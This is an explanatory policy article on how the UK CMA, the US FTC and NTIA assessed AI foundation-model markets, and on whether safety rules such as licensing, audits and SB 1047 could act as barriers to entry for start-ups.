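# Competition authorities on AI foundation models and regulation as a barrier to entry

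## How regulation can keep new firms out of a market

Competition authorities are public bodies that try to keep markets open by investigating cartels, reviewing mergers and acting against dominant companies that shut out rivals. In 2023 and 2024, two of them, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined the young market for AI foundation models, as did a US policy agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). They focused mostly on obstacles that private companies control, such as access to chips and data. But laws can also keep firms out. Governments were starting to write safety rules for AI, and the cost of complying with a rule may be a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one.

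### The models and the three agencies

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify because the weights are public.

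The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the first report of its review, divides the market into an upstream level, where developers make and distribute foundation models, and a downstream level, where firms use the models in products and the developers may also compete. A company that builds a legal research tool on another firm's model enters downstream and does not need to train one. A safety rule for model developers may never apply to this company directly, but it would still affect the company if it made models more expensive or discouraged developers from publishing weights.

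The CMA is the UK's main competition and consumer protection authority. It can fine cartels, block mergers and investigate whole markets. When it launched its review in May 2023, the CMA planned to study private barriers to entry such as data, computing power, talent and funding. It left the wider problem of aligning AI with human aims to other bodies, and said its findings might lead to recommendations to the government. The FTC enforces US antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, acts against unfair and deceptive practices, and can order companies to hand over information for its studies. NTIA is part of the Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It is not a competition authority and cannot bring antitrust cases.

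None of the three agencies can strike down a safety law. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1943 that antitrust law does not generally forbid a state to restrict competition through its own legislation, and in 1961 that it does not generally forbid a company to lobby for such legislation. The agencies therefore mostly advise on regulation, as they have long done in other industries. The US government's note to the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005), a meeting of competition officials from mostly rich countries, describes how the FTC and the Justice Department criticised state laws that require a new health care provider to prove an unmet need for its services. Established providers often oppose newcomers' applications, and some have kept competitors out for decades.

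### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry, and whether regulation counts as one depends on the definition. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, sets out the two definitions that dominate antitrust writing. Joe Bain defined a barrier as anything that lets established firms keep their prices above the lowest achievable average cost in the long run without attracting new competitors. George Stigler defined it as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in the industry do not bear.

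Suppose a law required every developer to put its models through the same safety tests at the same cost. Stigler would not consider this a barrier to entry, since incumbents pay too, but Bain could well consider it one.

A model in Schmalensee's paper shows how a cost that every firm must pay can still keep newcomers out. Demand is Q = 1 − P, where Q is the quantity sold and P is the price. Production costs nothing, but each firm must first pay a one-off cost F that it can never recover. A monopolist does best at a price of 1/2, where it sells 1/2 and takes in 1/4. If one newcomer enters and each firm chooses its best output given the other's, both sell 1/3 at a price of 1/3, and each takes in 1/9, or about 0.111. If F is 0.12, the newcomer would lose money, so it stays out, and the incumbent, which paid the same 0.12, keeps charging the monopoly price. Schmalensee was writing about sunk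 costs in general, but F could be the cost of obtaining a licence.

Next, suppose the law exempts what incumbents have already done, such as every model released before a certain date. The newcomer pays for tests that the incumbent never had to pass, which is a barrier under both definitions. Yet in Schmalensee's model the exemption makes no difference to entry. The newcomer's decision depends on its own cost and on what it can earn after entering, and neither changes when the incumbent gets its 0.12 back. Unequal treatment may therefore be unfair without being what keeps firms out, so ending it would not necessarily let them in.

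US antitrust practice is closer to Bain. The US note to the OECD quotes a federal appeals court that listed "certain regulatory requirements" among entry barriers. It also describes proposals by several states to let only lawyers supervise the closing of a house sale. Every provider would have needed the same licence, but the cost would have excluded cheaper firms that handled only closings and had no other use for legal training. A specialised AI developer could be in a similar position if the law required tests designed for general-purpose models.

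### A worked example of compliance costs

The figures in this example are invented. A safety law costs each developer £10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.1% of revenue for an incumbent that earns £10 billion a year, but 50% for a small rival that earns £20 million. The table compares this with two other ways of designing the rule.

| Design of the rule | Incumbent earning £10 billion | Rival earning £20 million |
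|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of £10 million | £10 million (0.1%) | £10 million (50%) |
| Cost of 0.1% of revenue | £10 million (0.1%) | £20,000 (0.1%) |
| Fixed cost of £10 million, with firms under £500 million exempt | £10 million (0.1%) | Nothing |

If the cost of complying with a regulation is proportional to revenue, small firms are not at a disadvantage because of their size. This is harder to arrange for audits than for fees, because testing a dangerous model takes about the same amount of work whether a small or a large firm built it.

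A size threshold, which several US state laws on AI now use, fully protects the rival while it stays small. Once its revenue reaches £500 million, the rival must pay the full £10 million compliance cost, which is 2% of its revenue and twenty times the incumbent's share. If it keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, its revenue has to reach about £600 million before it makes more profit than it did just below the threshold. This could slow some firms' growth, but it is a far smaller obstacle than losing half of all revenue. A threshold also reduces safety, because a small company can build a dangerous model and would still be exempt.

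Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also be misleading. A start-up that trains a very large model may spend £500 million of its investors' money before it sells anything. A £10 million compliance cost is then infinite relative to its revenue, but only 2% of what it must spend to enter the market. Fixed costs therefore most burden developers with small budgets, such as a firm that adapts an open-weight model for one industry, if the law covers those developers at all. These costs do much less to stop a well-funded company from challenging the leading developers of foundation models.

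### When an incumbent gains from a costly rule

An incumbent might support a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a paper that the FTC's own Bureau of Economics circulated, worked out when this pays. They considered one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. If the small firms' costs go up, they produce less or leave, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. It gains if that price rise exceeds the rise in its own average cost:

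ΔP > ΔAC

Here ΔP is the price rise at unchanged output and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's cost per unit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the firm can usually increase its profit further by adjusting its output.

An incumbent may profit from a costly law even if the only rival it drives out is small. Suppose the incumbent sells 100 million subscriptions at £100 a year, and the rival sells 200,000. Complying with the law costs each firm £10 million a year, which is 10p per subscription for the incumbent and £50 for the rival. The rival closes, and total supply falls by about 0.2%. If a 1% fall in supply raises the price by 1%, the price rises by about 20p, and the incumbent collects an extra £20 million, twice what it spends on compliance. But if customers are more sensitive to price, and a 1% fall in supply raises the price by only a third of 1%, the incumbent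 collects only about £7 million extra and is worse off than before the law.

Some rules raise the cost of each additional unit instead, for example by requiring a developer to monitor every use of its model. For these, Salop and Scheffman derived a condition that is equivalent to the following price rise:

ΔP = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ))

ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly demand and the small firms' supply respond to price, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If both elasticities are 1, a £1 increase in the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by about 17p when the dominant firm's share is 80%, and by about 33p when it is 50%. A firm with nearly the whole market therefore gains little by raising the costs of its few small competitors. It would gain more by excluding serious challengers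 that have not yet entered the market.

A firm that starts a price war loses money now in the hope of profits later, whereas a costly rule can be profitable for it from the start and is difficult to reverse. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Still, the condition only identifies a motive. A rule that meets it can be worth having, since the model leaves out the accidents a rule might prevent, and a company can support a profitable rule for honest reasons.

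The rules discussed so far bind every firm in a market, but much of competition law binds only firms with market power. The US ban on monopolisation, section 2 of the Sherman Act, applies to companies that have monopoly power or threaten to gain it. The UK's digital markets regime, which Parliament enacted in 2024, lets the CMA impose special duties on a very large technology firm once it has designated that firm as having entrenched market power. Such duties may be badly designed or discourage investment, but their direct costs fall on the incumbent. The objection that regulation is a barrier to entry therefore applies to general duties such as licensing, testing and audits, but usually not to duties that bind only powerful firms.

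### The licensing proposal of May 2023

Licensing is the strictest of these general duties, because a firm without a licence may not operate at all. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised the idea before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above that threshold and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards that a model must meet before release, and independent audits.

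An obvious objection, raised at the hearing itself, was that a leading company was asking for rules that would keep others from following it into the market. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also favoured a new agency, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to control: "we just keep out the little players". The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, cautioned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration, Altman said he expected only a small number of companies to make the most advanced models. He saw some benefit in having fewer companies to watch, but added that consumers needed a choice.

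Altman had already answered the charge before Marcus made it. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that new laws should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers. He said the threshold for regulation could be based on the computing power used in training, which would be easiest, or on what a model can do, which he preferred. One such capability was helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google", and warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller firm could not. Later that month, OpenAI repeated in a statement that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

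This reply works well for downstream firms and small developers, whom the proposal would largely have left alone. It is weaker for a new company that wants to build a model as capable as OpenAI's. Such a company would need a licence, and it is the kind of competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear. Altman did not say how much a licence would cost, how long it would take to get, or whether models already on the market would need one, and these details would determine how much the requirement held new companies back. If the threshold for needing a licence stayed fixed while training became cheaper, it would cover more and smaller firms each year. Altman accepted that a threshold based on computing power would have to change.

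The large companies also disagreed among themselves. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside Altman, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. OpenAI's position has since shifted. Fortune (2025) contrasted the licensing proposal with Altman's appearance before the Senate in May 2025, when he urged the country to keep doing what had worked. In September 2026 the company again wanted binding rules, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not for start-ups, but did not ask for licences. It is a little odd that OpenAI dropped licensing as competition grew if it had wanted it mainly as protection, although the political mood had also changed. Anthropic, a rival, has now made the proposal closest to the one from 2023. According to the Institute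 for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's federal framework of June 2026 cannot block a model's deployment, while the framework Anthropic published eight days later would let the government do so.

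## The UK Competition and Markets Authority's two reports, and what followed

The CMA published its initial report in September 2023, after hearing from over 70 stakeholders, including model developers, businesses that use the models, consumer groups and academics. Most of what the CMA learned about entry concerned a new developer's need for data, computing power, expertise and money.

### The obstacles that private firms control

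Data looked fairly easy to get. Developers had trained several well-known models, including Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-3, entirely on freely available sources. But the CMA cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out within three years, and the owners of sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow were raising their prices for data. Developers also needed examples and ratings from people to teach a model how to behave. These could cost tens of millions of dollars, which some stakeholders thought a start-up with venture capital could afford.

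Computing power was a harder problem. Estimates of training costs ran from about $4 million for LLaMA to $100 million for a much larger model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million on GPT-4. Most developers rented chips from cloud companies and might have to wait six to nine months for reserved capacity. Adapting an existing model was far cheaper, and researchers made three chatbots from LLaMA for $100 to $600 each. A rule that discouraged companies from publishing model weights would remove this cheaper way to enter the market.

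Experienced staff were scarce because few people outside the industry had worked on a large training run. Money was easier to find. The French start-up Mistral, for example, raised $113 million when it was four weeks old.

This part of the report mentions regulation mostly in passing. None of the three biggest cloud companies offered Nvidia's A100 chip in the UK. The CMA noted that this was a problem for British developers who trained models on sensitive or personal data, because restrictions on storing such data abroad could prevent them from using foreign data centres. The restrictions would have mattered much less if the chips had been available in the UK.

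### Safety, copyright and a warning about regulation

The CMA discussed the effects of regulation in paragraphs 6.45 to 6.50, but said a detailed assessment was beyond the scope of its review. It listed four safety concerns: misuse, such as fraud; false information; bias; and misalignment, where a model acts against its designers' intentions or human values. It said consumer law would help with some of these, but governments might also need wider safety regulation, for example if competition had not led companies to invest enough in safety.

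The CMA did not explain why competition might fail in this way, but one reason is that customers do not bear all the harm a model causes. A business will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes in its accounts, but it has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger commit fraud. Competition can therefore improve accuracy and still leave other kinds of safety underfunded.

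Open-weight models, which the CMA calls open-source, may be important for competition, but criminals can get them more easily, and safety measures are hard to maintain once anyone can change the model. The CMA thought regulation might be needed to balance these concerns, but did not say where the balance lay. It was more definite that strong intellectual property rights can raise entrants' costs and hinder competition in the short run, even when they encourage innovation later. It gave access to high-quality data as an example.

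In paragraph 6.50, the CMA warned about regulation in general. It wrote that rules should be proportionate and aimed at identified risks, because overly burdensome ones could lead to concentration and become "a significant barrier to entry in its own right". None of the report's more than 440 footnotes supports this statement.

The CMA could have tested the warning against the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act, which it had described a few pages earlier. The draft required developers of foundation models to register them in an EU database, set up a quality management system, take steps against bias in their data and write technical documentation for downstream firms. It exempted much open-source AI, but not open-source foundation models. The CMA listed these duties but did not consider what they would cost a start-up.

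Paragraph 7.3, which lists things that could undermine the CMA's proposed principles for the market, also does not mention regulation. The list covers mergers, leading firms that block challengers, restrictions on switching, closed ecosystems, anti-competitive conduct such as bundling, and misleading output from models. The CMA said the list was not exhaustive, so the omission does not contradict paragraph 6.50, but it does suggest that regulation was low among the CMA's concerns.

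### The update of April 2024

Seven months later the CMA was more worried about the market, and its worries were still about private firms. Developers had released over 120 more foundation models, bringing the known total to more than 330. But the CMA had identified over 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia. It saw three main risks. Companies that control inputs such as chips could withhold them from rivals. Powerful companies could use their existing products to steer customers towards particular AI services. And partnerships could extend the market power that large companies already had.

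The CMA also finalised its principles for the industry, reducing them from seven to six. It wanted developers to have access to the inputs they need, a lasting diversity of models and business models, and real choice for customers. A fourth principle, fair dealing, meant that companies should not use bundling or favour their own products to shut out better ones. The other two, transparency and accountability, were mainly intended to protect consumers. The CMA could only urge companies to follow these principles, but it could act against conduct that broke competition or consumer law.

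In paragraphs 57 to 59 of the update, which deal with regulation, the CMA wrote that it would be concerned if the market stopped sustaining a range of models, including open ones. It then warned of "chilling effects on competition" if rules were so burdensome that only larger firms could comply. This warning was more specific than the one in 2023 because it identified smaller firms and firms with disruptive business models as the groups that might lose out.

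An exemption for small firms may not protect the second group. Suppose a law required developers to monitor how people use their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers could pay to do this, but a company that publishes its weights could not comply, whatever its size, because it cannot see how people use the model on their own computers.

In paragraph 59 the CMA added that regulation and competition can support each other if the rules are targeted and proportionate. Safer models may make customers more confident, and more customers leave room for more firms. Schmalensee's model can show how large this effect would have to be. Two competing firms each take in about 0.111, so a newcomer makes a profit if entry costs 0.10. A safety law that adds 0.02 to that cost keeps the newcomer out unless it also increases demand by more than 8%, which would raise each firm's takings above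 0.12.

The CMA estimated neither the cost nor the increase in demand. In a longer technical report, it cited an official survey in which 36% of adults said AI could not have a positive impact on their lives, with reasons that included worries about too little monitoring and regulation. This is a hint about demand, but what people say in a survey is weak evidence of what they would buy.

Public rules could also lower an entrant's costs directly. One stakeholder told the CMA that effective competition requires standard benchmarks, but that they are expensive to build and firms may have no incentive to share them, so government could have a role. A new developer with a good model but no reputation would probably gain more from a trusted public test than OpenAI or Google would.

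### The Lords committee and regulatory capture

The CMA also "fully" endorsed a recommendation in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. The committee was worried that regulatory capture could happen in two ways. Companies could lobby for rules that suit them, or officials without technical knowledge could come to rely on a narrow group of private experts. The second could produce rules that keep out new competitors without anyone intending it.

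The committee therefore suggested that the government measure how new policies affect competition, have people challenge its proposals systematically, train officials, and consult publicly on technical standards. It still wanted safety regulation, with mandatory tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and thought it naive to rely on voluntary commitments.

The committee called the risk of capture "real and growing", but its evidence was mostly about influence and opinion, such as reports that large technology companies were funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI. It did not identify a British AI rule that had already favoured incumbents. Some of its witnesses also had a commercial interest in the issue. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral, warned against a "government-protected cartel". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases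 open models, asked the government to make open innovation and competition "an explicit policy objective", which is close to what the committee recommended. These witnesses may well have been right, and the committee knew that developers of open and closed models were each seeking favourable rules.

The Conservative government gave a partial answer. Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, replied in April that any rules for highly capable models should be targeted and should avoid or minimise harm to valuable open-source work. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained of a lack of action on competition and capture. In another letter in May, Donelan said that promoting competition was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation. Before legislating, the government would consider whether new measures would "unduly dampen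 innovation and competition". She added that the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was not a regulator and would not determine regulation.

### The companies that had already copied the web

The CMA's most concrete example of a legal barrier, in paragraph 3.8 of the technical report, concerns copyright and data protection and has little to do with safety. Many developers had trained their models on scraped data, which software copies automatically from websites, and courts and regulators in several countries had not settled when this was lawful. The CMA said that restrictions might benefit firms that owned large collections of data or could afford to buy access. They might also open a gap between early movers that had already trained on scraped data and later entrants that could not.

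A restriction that applied only to future training would be a barrier under Stigler's definition, because newcomers would have to pay for material that incumbents had copied for free. Newcomers' disadvantage would shrink if courts made incumbents pay for past copying. It would also shrink over time, since incumbents need fresh data for their next models and would have to buy it under the same rules. Incumbents would keep an advantage only to the extent that they could keep using their old data or models built from it.

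Under Bain's definition, it would also be a barrier if the cost were large enough. The technical report mentions that Apple was reportedly exploring deals with news publishers worth at least $50 million. Suppose a newcomer had to spend that much on licences. That would have been 44% of the $113 million Mistral raised in June 2023, but only 12% of the roughly $415 million it raised that December. A cost that could have stopped the company in June might therefore have been affordable six months later. As in Schmalensee's model, charging incumbents the same amount for their past copying would not by itself enable the newcomer to enter.

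The barrier might not be high. The CMA understood that developers regarded no single source of data as a "must-have", and developers were turning to licensed data, open data sets and synthetic data, which existing models can generate. Later entrants can also learn from the first entrants' legal mistakes. But synthetic data is not equally available to everyone. According to the CMA's initial report, Google's and OpenAI's terms restricted the use of their services to develop competing models, whereas an incumbent can freely use output from its own services.

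### Was it too early to warn?

The CMA did not estimate the cost of complying with any rule, or name a rule that had kept a firm out, in either of its two main passages on regulation. This was partly because China's rules on generative AI had taken effect only a month before the initial report and the EU's law was still a draft. But the complaint that the reports are speculative and indecisive is partly justified. The initial report left open six large questions about the development of models, including whether they would need to keep growing and whether open models would remain competitive. The CMA did give prices, waiting times and named partnerships that others could check when it discussed private barriers, but on the burden of safety rules it gave only a general principle that would apply equally well to banking or medicines.

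The case for speaking early is that evidence may come too late to be useful. Statistics rarely capture a firm that never starts because of a rule, and lawmakers can change a draft more easily than a law that companies have already spent money to obey. A CMA witness told the Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that how the market would develop was uncertain and that the principles were meant to guide it towards a better outcome. The committee's own examples show that regulation can be too strict or come too late. An 1865 law required someone to walk in front of a motor car with a red flag. Drivers did not have to wear seat belts until 1983, almost a century after seat belts were invented.

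An early warning would have been more useful if the CMA had said what to look for, such as a compliance cost above a certain share of a start-up's budget. France's competition authority took a similar view of the risk in its June 2024 opinion on generative AI. It asked the bodies that apply the EU AI Act to make sure the law did not hold back smaller firms and that the largest firms did not misuse it to their advantage.

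### Britain from 2024 to 2026

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 worried that the CMA's own regulation could be burdensome. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, at first on an interim basis. In May they issued a strategic steer asking the CMA to support economic growth and investment and to act quickly, predictably and proportionately. This may reduce costs for business in general but may not help entrants. A start-up that depends on a dominant company's cloud or app store may find entry harder if the CMA becomes more reluctant to act against that company.

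The CMA has kept working on AI, mostly through powers aimed at large firms and through existing law. In March 2025 it ended its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after finding that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. That October it designated Google as having strategic market status in search under the digital markets regime. The designation covered the AI summaries in Google's results but not its Gemini assistant.

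In March 2026 the CMA published research and guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks for people or businesses. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that consumer law applies to an agent's actions just as it does to a person's. The CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), also states that the CMA is committed to encouraging the use of AI. The maximum fine for breaking consumer law is generally 10% of worldwide turnover, so it grows with the size of the company. The cost of checking that an agent obeys the law may not grow in the same way, so it could be a heavier burden for a small firm.

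Britain still has no dedicated AI law requiring developers of foundation models to obtain a licence or pass safety tests, so the effect the CMA feared from such rules cannot yet be measured there. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). International agreement could help entrants if it let a start-up test its model once and sell it in many countries, but it would also make a badly designed rule harder to escape.

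## The US Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan and after

The FTC paid less attention than the CMA to whether AI rules could keep new firms out. Lina Khan, who chaired it from June 2021 to January 2025, worried more that the government would do too little. Mintz (2024) reported a talk in which she recalled that officials in the early 2000s had expected digital markets to correct themselves and had thought it best to "get out of the way". She did not want to repeat that approach with AI.

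### Chips, data, staff and partnerships

Khan called for AI to be regulated in a *New York Times* article on 3 May 2023, thirteen days before Altman proposed licences in the Senate. She mostly meant enforcing existing laws. Asked about the article in an interview, she said AI companies were not working in a regulatory vacuum, CIO Dive reported. At Stanford that November she repeated that there was "no exemption" for AI (Crawford, 2023, *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I*).

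*Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) describes the article's main examples, two old antitrust cases. The government sued IBM in 1969, and under that pressure the company began selling software separately from its computers, which helped an independent software industry grow. In 1982, AT&T settled another case by agreeing to give up its 23 local telephone companies, and telecommunications patenting rose by 19% between 1981 and 1990. These cases are reasonable evidence that government action can open a market, but each remedy applied to only one dominant firm, so they have little bearing on general safety rules.

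FTC staff described the private barriers in more detail in a June 2023 post. Established companies had years of data from their users, and their models might improve as more people used them. Cloud companies could lock in customers by charging high fees to move data elsewhere. The staff did not discuss licensing and mentioned regulation as an obstacle only in passing, writing that newcomers might struggle to collect data in highly regulated fields such as healthcare and finance.

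In a comment to the US Copyright Office later in 2023, the FTC warned that large technology firms could afford exclusive licences to copyrighted training data and could protect their users against legal claims, which might entrench them further. *The FTC is Meddling in AI Creativity in Its Comments* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called this a no-win position for companies, because the FTC also criticised those that did not pay. The two criticisms are compatible if the problem is exclusive licensing, since a publisher can sell the same licence to many developers. But if the law required licences and even non-exclusive ones were expensive, the barrier would come from copyright law. The FTC did not distinguish between these two cases.

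In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Khan was looking for chokepoints in chips, computing power, models and applications, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. In return the cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue, and the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The developers also got computing power at a discount, so a newcomer without such a partner might have to pay more for the same chips.

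FTC staff thought the partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and make it costly for OpenAI or Anthropic to change cloud provider. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* concluded that the FTC had "found nothing". That is too harsh, since the staff had seen nonpublic contract terms. However, the staff did not show that any partnership had kept a rival out.

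### Open weights and the Y Combinator speech

On 10 July 2024 the FTC's Office of Technology published a post on open-weight models. *Comments of Andy Jung* (Jung, 2024) quotes its main points, which are that such models can drive competition, improve choice and reduce costs, but that the "lowered costs and barriers" also help people who send spam or run scams.

Khan then joined the heads of the CMA, the European Commission's competition arm and the US Justice Department's antitrust division in a statement on 23 July. *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) lists much the same three risks from private companies as the CMA's April update, but leaves out the update's warning about regulation. The four agencies promised to examine closely any claim that making products work together must harm privacy or security.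 A dominant company can use a safety argument to shut out rivals and could use the same argument to ask for a law, but the agencies did not address the second possibility.

Two days later Khan spoke at Y Combinator, a San Francisco company that funds and advises start-ups. Her argument in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024) starts from the high cost of building a foundation model. A start-up that uses open weights can avoid most of that cost and spend its money on a product. Its investors can pay for new uses of AI instead of another training run. The start-up also depends less on closed developers, which can suddenly raise the price of access to their models.

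Open-weight models can limit what a start-up pays for a closed model, even if it never uses an open one. Suppose a start-up pays $1 million a year for a closed model and could run an open model of similar quality for $1.2 million. If switching is easy, the closed developer can't charge much more than $1.2 million without losing the customer. Without the open model, the developer could raise the price until the start-up gave up the product.

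These benefits mostly go to firms that build products on top of models. They are less useful to a firm that wants to sell its own leading foundation model. Such a firm can learn from published models or train them further, but it must also persuade customers to pay when a rival gives away a substitute.

The first of Khan's three cautions was that a firm may open its technology to attract developers and then close it once they depend on it. She gave the example of Facebook, which, according to an FTC lawsuit, let other companies build apps that worked with its network and later restricted those that challenged it. The tactic is less effective with model weights, because a start-up that has downloaded a model can usually keep running it. But the developer can keep its next model private, and the old one soon falls behind newer ones.

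Khan's second caution was about licence terms that stop other developers from competing. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for instance, barred companies from using the model's output to improve other large language models. Her third was about misuse. People were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others, including children, without consent. Khan did not propose a rule to prevent this or discuss what one might cost a developer.

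The other obstacles Khan named in the speech also came from private companies. She said dominant companies were locking up talent with non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, and that the FTC had banned these clauses. The ban was a regulation meant to lower a barrier to entry, but a federal court blocked it the month after the speech. It would have changed little in California, which already refused to enforce most such clauses.

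Khan did not describe AI rules or licensing as a barrier to entry in this speech or the joint statement, and Axios, CIO Dive and Crawford do not report her doing so in their accounts of her other talks. She came closest after leaving office, in an interview with the economist Paul Krugman on 14 July 2026 (Krugman 2026, *Lina Khan on AI and More*). Krugman asked whether the government might write rules to favour big companies that had courted President Trump. Khan saw a real risk that the largest incumbents would "get rules and regulations that are personally favoring them" at the expense of start-ups. She was talking about access to the White House, not safety tests or licences.

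### California's SB 1047

While Khan was praising open weights, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a safety bill that Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

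Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, cited the FTC's post to argue against SB 1047 at a public FTC meeting on 1 August. He said the FTC was wise to celebrate open-weight models, whereas the bill would create a state agency to license them and would punish well-meaning entrepreneurs when others misused their models. Jung was wrong about the licence, because although the bill would have created a new state body, developers would not have needed its permission to release a model.

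Few start-ups would have spent $100 million on one training run, so the risk to small firms was mostly indirect. Many used weights from a company that could spend that much, such as Meta. If Meta feared liability for what others did with modified copies of its models, it might stop publishing them, and start-ups would lose the benefits Khan had described. A supporter of the bill could answer that it required only reasonable care, and that a developer should hesitate before publishing a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Khan had not taken a side on the bill, but her caution about misuse gives this answer some support. On 30 July, the federal government's NTIA (2024) supported open models and recommended monitoring their risks, without asking for restrictions.

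Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so nobody found out how Meta would have reacted to it becoming law. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A law without a size threshold would have answered this objection, but it would also have burdened many more small firms.

### Enforcing existing law instead

Jung wanted the FTC to rely on its existing powers against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Under this approach, a start-up needs no licence or audit before releasing its product, and the FTC already has to weigh benefits to competition. Lawmakers also do not have to decide in advance which models to cover. The Abundance Institute (2024), another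 think tank, argued that models can be open in dozens or hundreds of ways, which makes it very hard to draw a principled line between open and closed.

Enforcement usually comes after the harm. That may be tolerable for a misleading advertisement, which a company can withdraw and pay for, but not for a model that helps someone release a dangerous virus. Khan acknowledged weaknesses in the FTC's powers. She told Axios that companies might treat its fines as a cost of doing business, and at Stanford she asked Congress to restore its ability to recover money for defrauded consumers.

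Small firms may also find it harder to bear an uncertain cost than a known one. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance every year of facing an investigation that costs $5 million to defend against. The average cost is only $100,000 a year, and a large company can easily afford the full $5 million when an investigation happens. But one investigation could close a start-up with $3 million in the bank, even if it had done nothing wrong.

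The Rytr case illustrates this uncertainty. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose uses included generating product reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving users the means to write false reviews, and Rytr settled over the objections of the two Republican commissioners. In December 2025, under Republican leadership, the FTC set the settlement aside. Hogan Lovells (2025) took this as a sign that the agency would now want evidence of consumer harm before calling an AI product unfair. Congress had not changed the law, so a start-up that wanted to know its duties had to follow changes in the FTC's membership. A published rule with a clear exemption could be cheaper for such a firm than a broad standard, even if the standard appears to cost nothing to comply with.

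### The FTC after Khan

Andrew Ferguson, one of the FTC's two Republican commissioners, made the plainest claim from within the agency that AI regulation protects incumbents. He wrote in September 2024 that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would stifle innovation and "further entrench Big Tech incumbents". Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, warned that month that new data and privacy requirements would create significant barriers to entry for smaller firms, according to JD Supra's *FTC Report highlights agency’s competition concerns related to data collection and usage*. Trump then chose Ferguson to replace Khan as chair. The Star's *Factbox-How Trump's new FTC chair views AI, Big Tech* (2024) described him as eager to pursue large technology companies but reluctant to regulate AI.

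Ferguson offered little evidence for his warning about regulation, but he held the staff's concerns about private barriers to a higher standard. In January 2025 he voted to publish the staff's report on partnerships but told readers to skip the section on possible effects, or to read it with "tremendous skepticism", because he considered it speculation. The same statement, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), supports his own warning with a footnote that quotes two of his earlier opinions.

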